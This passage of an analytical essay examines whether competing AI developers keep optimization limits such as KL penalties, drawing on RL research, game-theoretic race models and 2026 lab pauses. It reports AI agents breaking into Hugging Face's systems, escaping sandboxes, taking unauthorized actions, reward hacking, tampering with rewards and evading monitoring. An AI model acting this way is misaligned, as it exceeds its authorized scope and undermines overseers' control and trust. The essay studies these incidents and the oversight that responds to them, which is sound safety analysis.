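If RL mostly teaches a model to give answers it could already find, a KL limit need not reduce performance much. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL does more than this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models make many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with RL solved more problems than their base models when given only one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when given hundreds. The researchers concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

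For example, a base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL might raise the success rate to nearly 100%, which looks like a new ability to anyone who sees only the first attempt, but the KL divergence is the same 4.6 nats as before. Even if the base model solves the problem only once in 256 attempts, 5.5 nats is enough to make it succeed nearly every time.

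Karan and Du reached a similar conclusion without any training in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They sampled answers from a base model in a way that favours those to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole. This nearly matched GRPO on mathematics problems like the ones used in GRPO's training, and beat it on some other tasks, including programming. But the method needs a lot of extra computation for each answer, so a company with millions of users might still prefer to pay for RL once.

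In one reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model given hundreds of attempts gets many answers right through faulty reasoning or luck. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the RL model stayed ahead. This criticism is fair for math problems with short numerical answers, which a model can guess, but less so for programs that have to pass many tests.

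The other reply is that earlier researchers stopped training too soon. Liu and colleagues found in *ProRL* that after prolonged training their model solved some problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. They kept replacing the reference model, so the KL penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point. If their result holds for large models, a fixed KL limit will reduce performance more as developers spend more on RL.

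RL can only build on successes that the model finds during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) counted how many successful groups of answers very small models needed to learn. A KL penalty with a weight of 1, together with a change in how GRPO scales its scores, left the number about the same. That weight is 25 times the common 0.04, so even a strong penalty doesn't necessarily keep a model from learning. The researchers caution, however, that their fit does not yet predict new settings.

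Yue and colleagues' results therefore suggest that much of the early gain from RL would be possible under a modest KL limit. Developers may have dropped the penalty because GRPO uses its KL budget inefficiently, rather than because good reasoning is very far from the base policy. But a rival that trains for much longer may well find solutions outside any modest limit.

### What the removal says about competition

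Parts of this record fit the objection well. DeepSeek's V3 report included the KL penalty in December 2024. By March 2025, ByteDance had published a recipe without it and was advertising a higher mathematics score than DeepSeek's. Removing the penalty took one change to the training objective and saved memory, and nobody had to organize the change or defend it to the public. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing it can also make a model less truthful, which mathematics scores don't measure.

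But most of these developers dropped the penalty where they thought the reward was hard to game. The penalty protects against errors in a learned reward model, and a program that checks a math answer has few errors to exploit, so dropping the penalty there is ordinary good engineering. Stronger evidence for the objection would be a developer that removed the penalty while still training on human approval, and the published reports contain little sign of this. DeepSeek, which combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of RL, kept a penalty and weakened it mainly where answers are easy to check.

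Few engineers seem to have thought of the KL penalty as a safety measure. They discuss it alongside learning rates and batch sizes, as a setting that affects training stability, and they keep it when it helps. Their decisions show how readily developers discard a technical setting that slows them down. A company might behave differently if it had publicly promised to keep a limit, or believed that removing it could cause a disaster. Keeping the penalty would also not have been enough to make these models safe. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that when the base policy is a learned imitation of trusted behaviour, a system can stay within a small KL divergence of it and still act in ways the people being imitated never would.

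The assumption that checkable rewards are hard to game will also become less safe as developers use them for more open-ended work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes RL on more than 24,000 software tasks and 50,000 search tasks, in which the model acts over many steps with real tools. A program that passes its tests may still be bad, and an agent has many more ways to produce a passing result than a model that only gives a numerical answer. Developers who dropped the KL penalty for competition mathematics will have to decide whether to restore it for this kind of work, where it would protect against more gaming but might also limit how much their models improve.

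## When competitors would keep a costly limit

If developers thought a limit was protecting them from a disaster, they might be slower to drop it than they were to drop the KL penalty. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models in which competitors trade safety against speed and a disaster would hurt them all. We can use these models to estimate how much speed competitors would sacrifice to keep a limit.

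None of the models includes a quantile or a KL penalty. Competitors in them choose how fast to develop AI or how much effort to put into safety, so the results apply to an optimization limit only to the extent that it slows a developer down or lowers its rank. Lost performance can be converted to lost time by estimating how long rivals take to gain the same amount. If a limit lowers a developer's score by 5 points and rivals raise theirs by 20 points a year, the developer loses about three months. If a quantilizer's base policy succeeds often enough that the limit doesn't reduce performance, the developer loses no time and, in all of these models, has no reason to remove the limit.

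### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins the race, and only the winner's safety affects whether a disaster happens.

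In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) assign a payoff of 1 to winning without a disaster, 0 to a disaster, and 1 − e to losing to a rival that avoids disaster, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0.4, a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it considers them equally bad.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses

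s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

A leader keeps a limit in full if its lead is at least e times the delay the limit causes, where e is the enmity between the teams. If full safety delays a team by six months and the leader is three months ahead, the runner-up can overtake only by giving up more than half of its safety, which would make a disaster more likely than not. At an enmity of 0.4, the runner-up would rather lose, since a safe defeat is worth 0.6 of a safe win, so the leader can keep the full limit even though the delay is twice its lead. At an enmity of 1, defeat is worth nothing, and the leader has to cut its safety in half to stay in front.

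More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The table uses Bova and colleagues' formula for the average risk of disaster. It assumes that capabilities are spread evenly over a range as wide as the capability a team gives up to be fully safe.

| Teams | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
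| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

These risks are high because safety precautions set a team back a lot compared with the differences in capability between teams. If capabilities vary over a range four times as wide, the risk with two teams and an enmity of 1 falls from 67% to 23%. An optimization limit is therefore more likely to last in a field where developers differ greatly in skill, data or computing power than in one where they are a few weeks' work apart.

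*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. Under the formula, a leader who knows that a rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its safety, which may explain this result. Later modeling by Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, found that making capabilities public reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023).

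Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of extremely large profits. The clause makes losing less bad, because part of the winner's profits goes to causes that the loser also values. If the winner gives away half and the firms consider those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.63. With two teams, the risk of disaster then falls from 67% to 49%. Firms would need to believe that a winner with enormous power would keep its promise, and a contract may not be enough to convince them.

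Jensen and colleagues study what happens when computing power gets cheaper. In their model, developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and better performance can make a system harder to keep safe, to a degree measured by θ. Suppose performance scales with the square root of the computing power used for it, and so does safety at any given level of performance. If a developer doubles the computing power for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 1.19 when θ is 0.5, but by 0.71 when θ is 2. Cheaper computing therefore makes a race between identical developers safer only if safety keeps up with performance.

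They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by making the race closer. But they accept that θ may be low or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars, and in such a market developers have little reason to cut safety.

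### Three labs that share the risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. The race takes place during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each later stage. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the business of all three.

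A lab that speeds up gets its profits sooner and has a better chance of winning the main commercial prize. The added danger threatens all three labs, but each lab considers only the threat to itself. If all three slow down together, nobody's chance of the prize changes. A racing lab would therefore accept a month of delay only if it reduced the danger 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they acted together.

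| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

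These figures illustrate an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then worked out how strongly the prize must depend on speed for labs to choose that share, so the model isn't evidence that labs would race this hard. The common rule in the last row is close to a complete halt lasting nearly six years, which no government is likely to impose. The 12-month version is a more realistic comparison, and it still has a 47% probability of catastrophe.

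Gan also tried a full-speed probability of 25%. Racing then carries a 25% risk and the common rule about 4%, so the difference shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A racing lab demands about 7 times as much from a month of delay as the labs would together, instead of 33 times. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, labs wouldn't choose the assumed research share, however strongly they competed for the prize. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, but they weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous.

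Making AI development safer can also lead labs to race harder. When Gan raised every lab's safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs increased their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk fell to 54%, whereas under a common rule with the same safety spending it would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before. An optimization limit that adds no delay could have the same effect if developers respond to the added safety by speeding up.

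### A limit that costs three months, or twelve

Gan's formulas can also show when one lab would keep an optimization limit that its rivals lack. Gan doesn't work out this case, and the arithmetic below assumes that the rivals don't change their behaviour.

Each month of delay divides a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.08. If a limit costs L months, the lab's chance of winning the prize is

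1 / (1 + 2e^(0.075L)),

which is a third when L is zero. The prize is worth three times what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and the lab discounts the future by 0.25% a month. With a three-month delay, its chance of the prize drops to 28.5%, and its expected reward if there is no catastrophe falls by about 8%. It keeps the limit only if its chance of surviving rises by enough to make up for this.

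Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of survival is e^(−H). A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. Each lab contributes a third of that, or 0.46.

| Delay caused by the limit | Lab's chance of the prize | Fall in total industry hazard needed | As a share of the lab's own hazard | Share each lab must remove if all three accept the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
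| 3 months | 28.5% | 0.08 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 17% | 0.31 | 68% | 2% |
| 19 months | 11% | 0.46 | 100% | 3% |

A lab benefits from keeping a three-month limit on its own if the limit prevents about a fifth of the danger that the lab itself creates. The probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 73%, but that justifies losing ground to two rivals because the lab would lose its whole business in a catastrophe. A 12-month limit would have to prevent two thirds of the lab's danger to be worth keeping. Beyond about 19 months, the lab would drop even a limit that made its own AI perfectly safe, because its rivals' AI would still be dangerous and one of those rivals would probably win.

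When the danger is lower, the lab will accept much less delay. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk and the chance of winning the prize depends on speed as much as before, each lab contributes a hazard of only 0.096. Even a perfect limit then justifies at most three and a half months of delay. But Gan's own 25% case assumes that the chance of winning depends far less on speed, since labs that see less danger need less encouragement to race. Under that assumption, a lab delayed by 12 months would still have about a 31% chance of the prize, and it would keep the limit if it prevented about 70% of the lab's own danger. Nobody has measured how much arriving early is worth to an AI company, and depending on the answer, the tolerable delay could range from months to a year or more.

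The last column of the table strongly supports a common rule. If three labs accept a year's delay together, it needs to remove only 2% of the danger to be worthwhile. But the comparison also shows that a developer might keep a modest limit without a rule if it believes that the limit works and that its own AI is a large part of the risk.

That belief would be easier to justify for some limits than for others. In Gan's model, delay reduces danger because safety researchers learn more in the meantime. An optimization limit would reduce danger directly, so a well-designed one could give a lab more safety per month than waiting would. But it could add almost no safety if the lab's main danger were something else, such as criminals misusing its AI.

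### When fear of disaster is enough

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much bleaker model, in which competitors race however large the catastrophe would be, because the shared loss cancels out of their decisions. Suppose a country is certain that its rival will deploy a dangerous AI tomorrow, and that a disaster is equally likely whoever deploys first. Deploying today then carries the same risk of disaster as waiting, so only the prize affects its decision.

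This reasoning depends on restraint having no effect on the danger. It fits a country that expects its rival to go ahead regardless, but it fits a chatbot company less well, because a limit on the company's product prevents accidents with that product. If competitors can respond to one another over time, one competitor's restraint may also encourage others to slow down.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms that "pace" keep their AI exactly at the threshold and run no risk.

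A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies keeps them pacing.
- If λ is between this and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
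- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which makes the cutoffs 0.5 and 1. Each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 when both race than when both pace, so both firms prefer racing together if the hazard is below 0.5. But a firm that slows down alone while its rival races gives up growth of 1. At a hazard of 0.9, therefore, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race.

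A firm that slows down alone may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, where the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that keeps racing. In such a market, a limit could fail even if every firm wanted to keep it and would lose very little by doing so. It could also survive without a law if firms came to expect restraint from each other.

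Firms are more likely to choose pacing over racing when the danger is greater, when they are more patient, and when safety improves faster. But if their AI is already far above the threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing. Firms that would have kept an optimization limit from the beginning may therefore refuse to return to it once they have gone well past it.

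Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new AI stays secret for a fixed period before the firm releases it. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead during this time, and its rival can respond only after the release. The delay makes no difference at low risk, where the firms race anyway, or at high risk, where a firm would rather pace than expose itself to the disaster. Between these, pacing lasts only if the secret period is short enough. With the numbers above and the discount rate of 3 from Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the longest secret period that still sustains pacing is, by their formula, about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

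Even after release, a developer's optimization limit may stay secret, since neither rivals nor buyers can see the KL penalty. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could use outside evaluators to reveal their progress before release. To reveal an optimization limit, the evaluators would also have to inspect the training settings.

This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because their teams choose a safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners, whereas firms in a continuing race can answer a rival's recklessness with their own, and that threat discourages recklessness. Information about whether a rival has kept its limit is therefore more likely to help than information about how far ahead it is.

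### What people did in a simulated race

These models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

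Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback. Only players who won or tied could have a setback, and it took away everything they had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose unsafe development in half of the rounds faced half of that maximum.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk didn't predict who would choose unsafe development.

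The rules of the game may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose safety earn 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and, even in the 90% group, has only a 10% chance of losing it. That player's expected reward rises to about 99. Developers may face similar incentives if a slightly looser limit puts them at the top of a leaderboard.

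The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people behaved differently from what their original model predicted. This group behaved differently from the other two. The test statistics and regressions point to more unsafe choices at 10%, as one would expect, although a figure caption in the paper describes the opposite.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In one regression, this multiplied the odds by about 2.4. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

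The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen safety in the previous round, players were more likely to switch to unsafe development the further behind they were. This effect was significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves, and a simpler regression showed a weak effect in the opposite direction. All the regressions left most of the variation in players' choices unexplained.

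The experiment also had no control group without rivals, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas real developers share the danger with their rivals and everyone else, which could make them more careful or less.

The players also saw every move their rival made. Developers don't, so if they too copy a rival's unsafe choices, they may make unsafe choices because they wrongly believe a rival has.

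## What developers and governments did under competition in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its safety policy to allow for careless rivals, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026. Yet in the summer of 2026 both companies paused some of their most advanced training for weeks while competing closely with each other. The policy changes support the objection that competition removes safety limits, and the pauses are the best recent evidence against it. Neither the policy changes nor the pauses involved a limit on optimization, so they mainly show how these companies treat precautions in general when those precautions could put them at a competitive disadvantage.

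### Two policies written with rivals in mind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. In hacking, for example, a model with "High" capability can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model with "Critical" capability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt ends.

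A section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards only if:

- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

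OpenAI justifies the exception by saying that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on threats to humanity's survival.

The conditions make a gradual weakening of safeguards harder. Two developers with the same policy couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a single developer without such a policy could lead one that has it to lower its standard. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI applies that test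 itself, and increases in risk that look negligible for each company may not be negligible when added together.

Anthropic's change went further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped that commitment because of what the company calls a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, and if a careful one paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. Semafor quotes an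 executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
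|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
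| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation the objection describes. Anthropic keeps some protections whatever its rivals do, such as filters meant to block help with making biological weapons. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the dangers of other companies' AI, its board and the trust that helps govern the company must explicitly approve the decision. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, still included the appendix on competitors.

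Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected careless competition, but admitted that no careless competitor had yet forced it to choose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such commitments from AI companies were worthless.

Anthropic's argument is about safety as well as profit, though. The company is probably right that one company's pause achieves much less than a pause by everyone. Its stronger claim, that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, is more doubtful. In Gan's model, when one lab nearly halted, its rivals slowed down somewhat in response and the danger fell. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if rivals responded very differently or if safety research suffered badly without the careful company.

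### What the companies stopped

The companies' own accounts are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table also relies on news reports for OpenAI's September decisions.

| Company and date | Trigger | What it stopped | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
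| Anthropic, April | Training environments multiplied faster than staff could vet them | Changes to the environments used in RL | About a month | Use of flagged environments, once fixed |
| OpenAI, summer | A break-in by its agents, and signs that its Astra model might be Critical | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned RL run | More than two weeks, until 28 August | That run, but not some smaller experiments |
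| Anthropic, August | Unauthorized actions by Claude models during tests | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL, but not some high-risk environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | RL and internal use, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | The planned October release | No end date given | Nothing announced |

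OpenAI's summer pause began after its agents, while taking a hacking test, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. This second trigger for the pause was a test result, so OpenAI was acting partly on a danger that had not yet caused an accident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had committed to slowing its own model over such concerns before.

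Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model did have Critical abilities and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

Anthropic at first seemed to take a different course. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Axios thought this might put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused part of its RL training. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

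Failures during testing also triggered the pause. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured a test environment. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic used the pause to build a detector for similar behaviour in its training environments.

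Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused new features. According to Anthropic, this was part of a security drive that began in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. That drive and the April freeze are better evidence of foresight than the August pause, because Anthropic began them before the summer's incidents became known.

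In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of what followed. The company set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and restarted training.

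Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI was ready to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

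Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a finished product could lose OpenAI sales, so this was potentially a bigger sacrifice than an 11-day pause. But a model that exceeds its instructions may also harm the customers who use it, and OpenAI still had the original Astra to sell. The decision therefore fits the view that developers hold back bad products out of self-interest at least as well as the view that they will make sacrifices for public safety.

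### Repairing the reward instead of limiting the search

In their accounts of these pauses, OpenAI describes stronger isolation, more monitoring and reward models that better detect unsafe behaviour, and Anthropic describes finding and repairing flawed training environments. Neither company mentions a quantile, a stronger KL penalty or any other lasting limit on how strongly its models optimize for reward. Both were trying to make strong optimization safer, which could reduce the need for such a limit but does not show that they would accept one.

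The nearest thing to an optimization limit came in February 2026, when Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic rolled training back three days, to a version from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments that had produced them.

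Going back to an earlier version undoes optimization much as stopping early would have prevented it. But Anthropic then resumed training on the improved environments, so it didn't limit how far the model could eventually move. It tried to improve the proxy and so move the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured further out, rather than stop at the old peak. This is a sensible response if developers can find the flaws. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

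Anthropic has since tested what happens without this quality control by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, was willing to tamper with its own reward, and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same hacking simulations.

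This gives a developer a selfish reason to take over-optimization seriously, since a model like that could attack the company's own systems. But developers can respond more easily by fixing environments than by weakening optimization, because better environments may improve the product as well as its safety. The experiment varied the quality of the rewards, so it does not show how much a KL penalty or early stopping would have helped on the same 80 environments.

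OpenAI's monitoring is a better test of whether a developer will accept a lasting disadvantage. The company now requires it for all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, so a fixed amount of compute would support about 17% less of the monitored work. A KL penalty that slowed training by as much would be a serious disadvantage, yet OpenAI adopted this monitoring without waiting for its rivals. However, its agents had just broken into another company, and the requirement was only weeks old when OpenAI described it. Keeping the requirement after memories of the incident fade would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's willingness to accept the disadvantage than adopting it was.

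### Whether pausing put anyone behind

OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure for the delay. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. That estimate leaves out the value of the research that OpenAI might otherwise have done, which could easily be higher.

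Astra still reached its first customers on 3 September, according to AFP. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the pause, so outsiders can't calculate how late the model was. Any damage from holding back the largest RL run might appear only in later models, where it would be hard to separate from other influences on their quality.

The pauses also overlapped. Anthropic's lasted for several weeks in August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold until the 28th, so each company lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone. The overlap seems to have been luck more than coordination. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August and Anthropic didn't announce its own until the 31st, so neither had a public promise from the other when it stopped.

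These are therefore real examples of unilateral restraint, but they required fairly little sacrifice. By the formula in Gan's model, half a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the main prize from 33.3% to about 32.5%. A purely selfish lab should accept the delay if it removes about 3% of the danger the lab itself creates, which seems a low threshold for a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers. By contrast, an optimization limit that made every new model slightly worse could put a developer further and further behind.

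It is also impossible to know what either company would have done if its rival alone had suffered an incident. Both had suffered similar, embarrassing failures within weeks of each other, and both were about to ask investors for money. A fairer test of the objection would be a company that kept a costly precaution for a year while losing customers to a competitor that had no incident, and this record contains no case close to that.

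### What the companies ask of each other

Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter that called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic regards its own pauses as pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. It distinguishes this from pacing across the field, which it says requires governments and industry to act together in a way that outsiders can verify. It wants a mechanism for such joint action as soon as possible.

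Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expanded on this in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The news agency ANI reports that he proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own to only the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

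The two companies therefore moved quickly on placing evaluators inside their labs, which doesn't slow training, but neither offered to slow down alone. The evaluators could still help in the way Fudenberg and Koh suggest, by revealing a company's progress to its rivals before release.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less persuaded. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is close to that of sceptics who expect companies to restrain themselves when they have good reason. The events of the summer support this view, but only for short delays after a visible problem.

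In its policy newsletter, OpenAI also called for changes to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, that would require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so the rule would raise costs more for rivals that don't. The request may be sincere, but it also suggests that OpenAI would rather not bear the cost alone.

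### Governments

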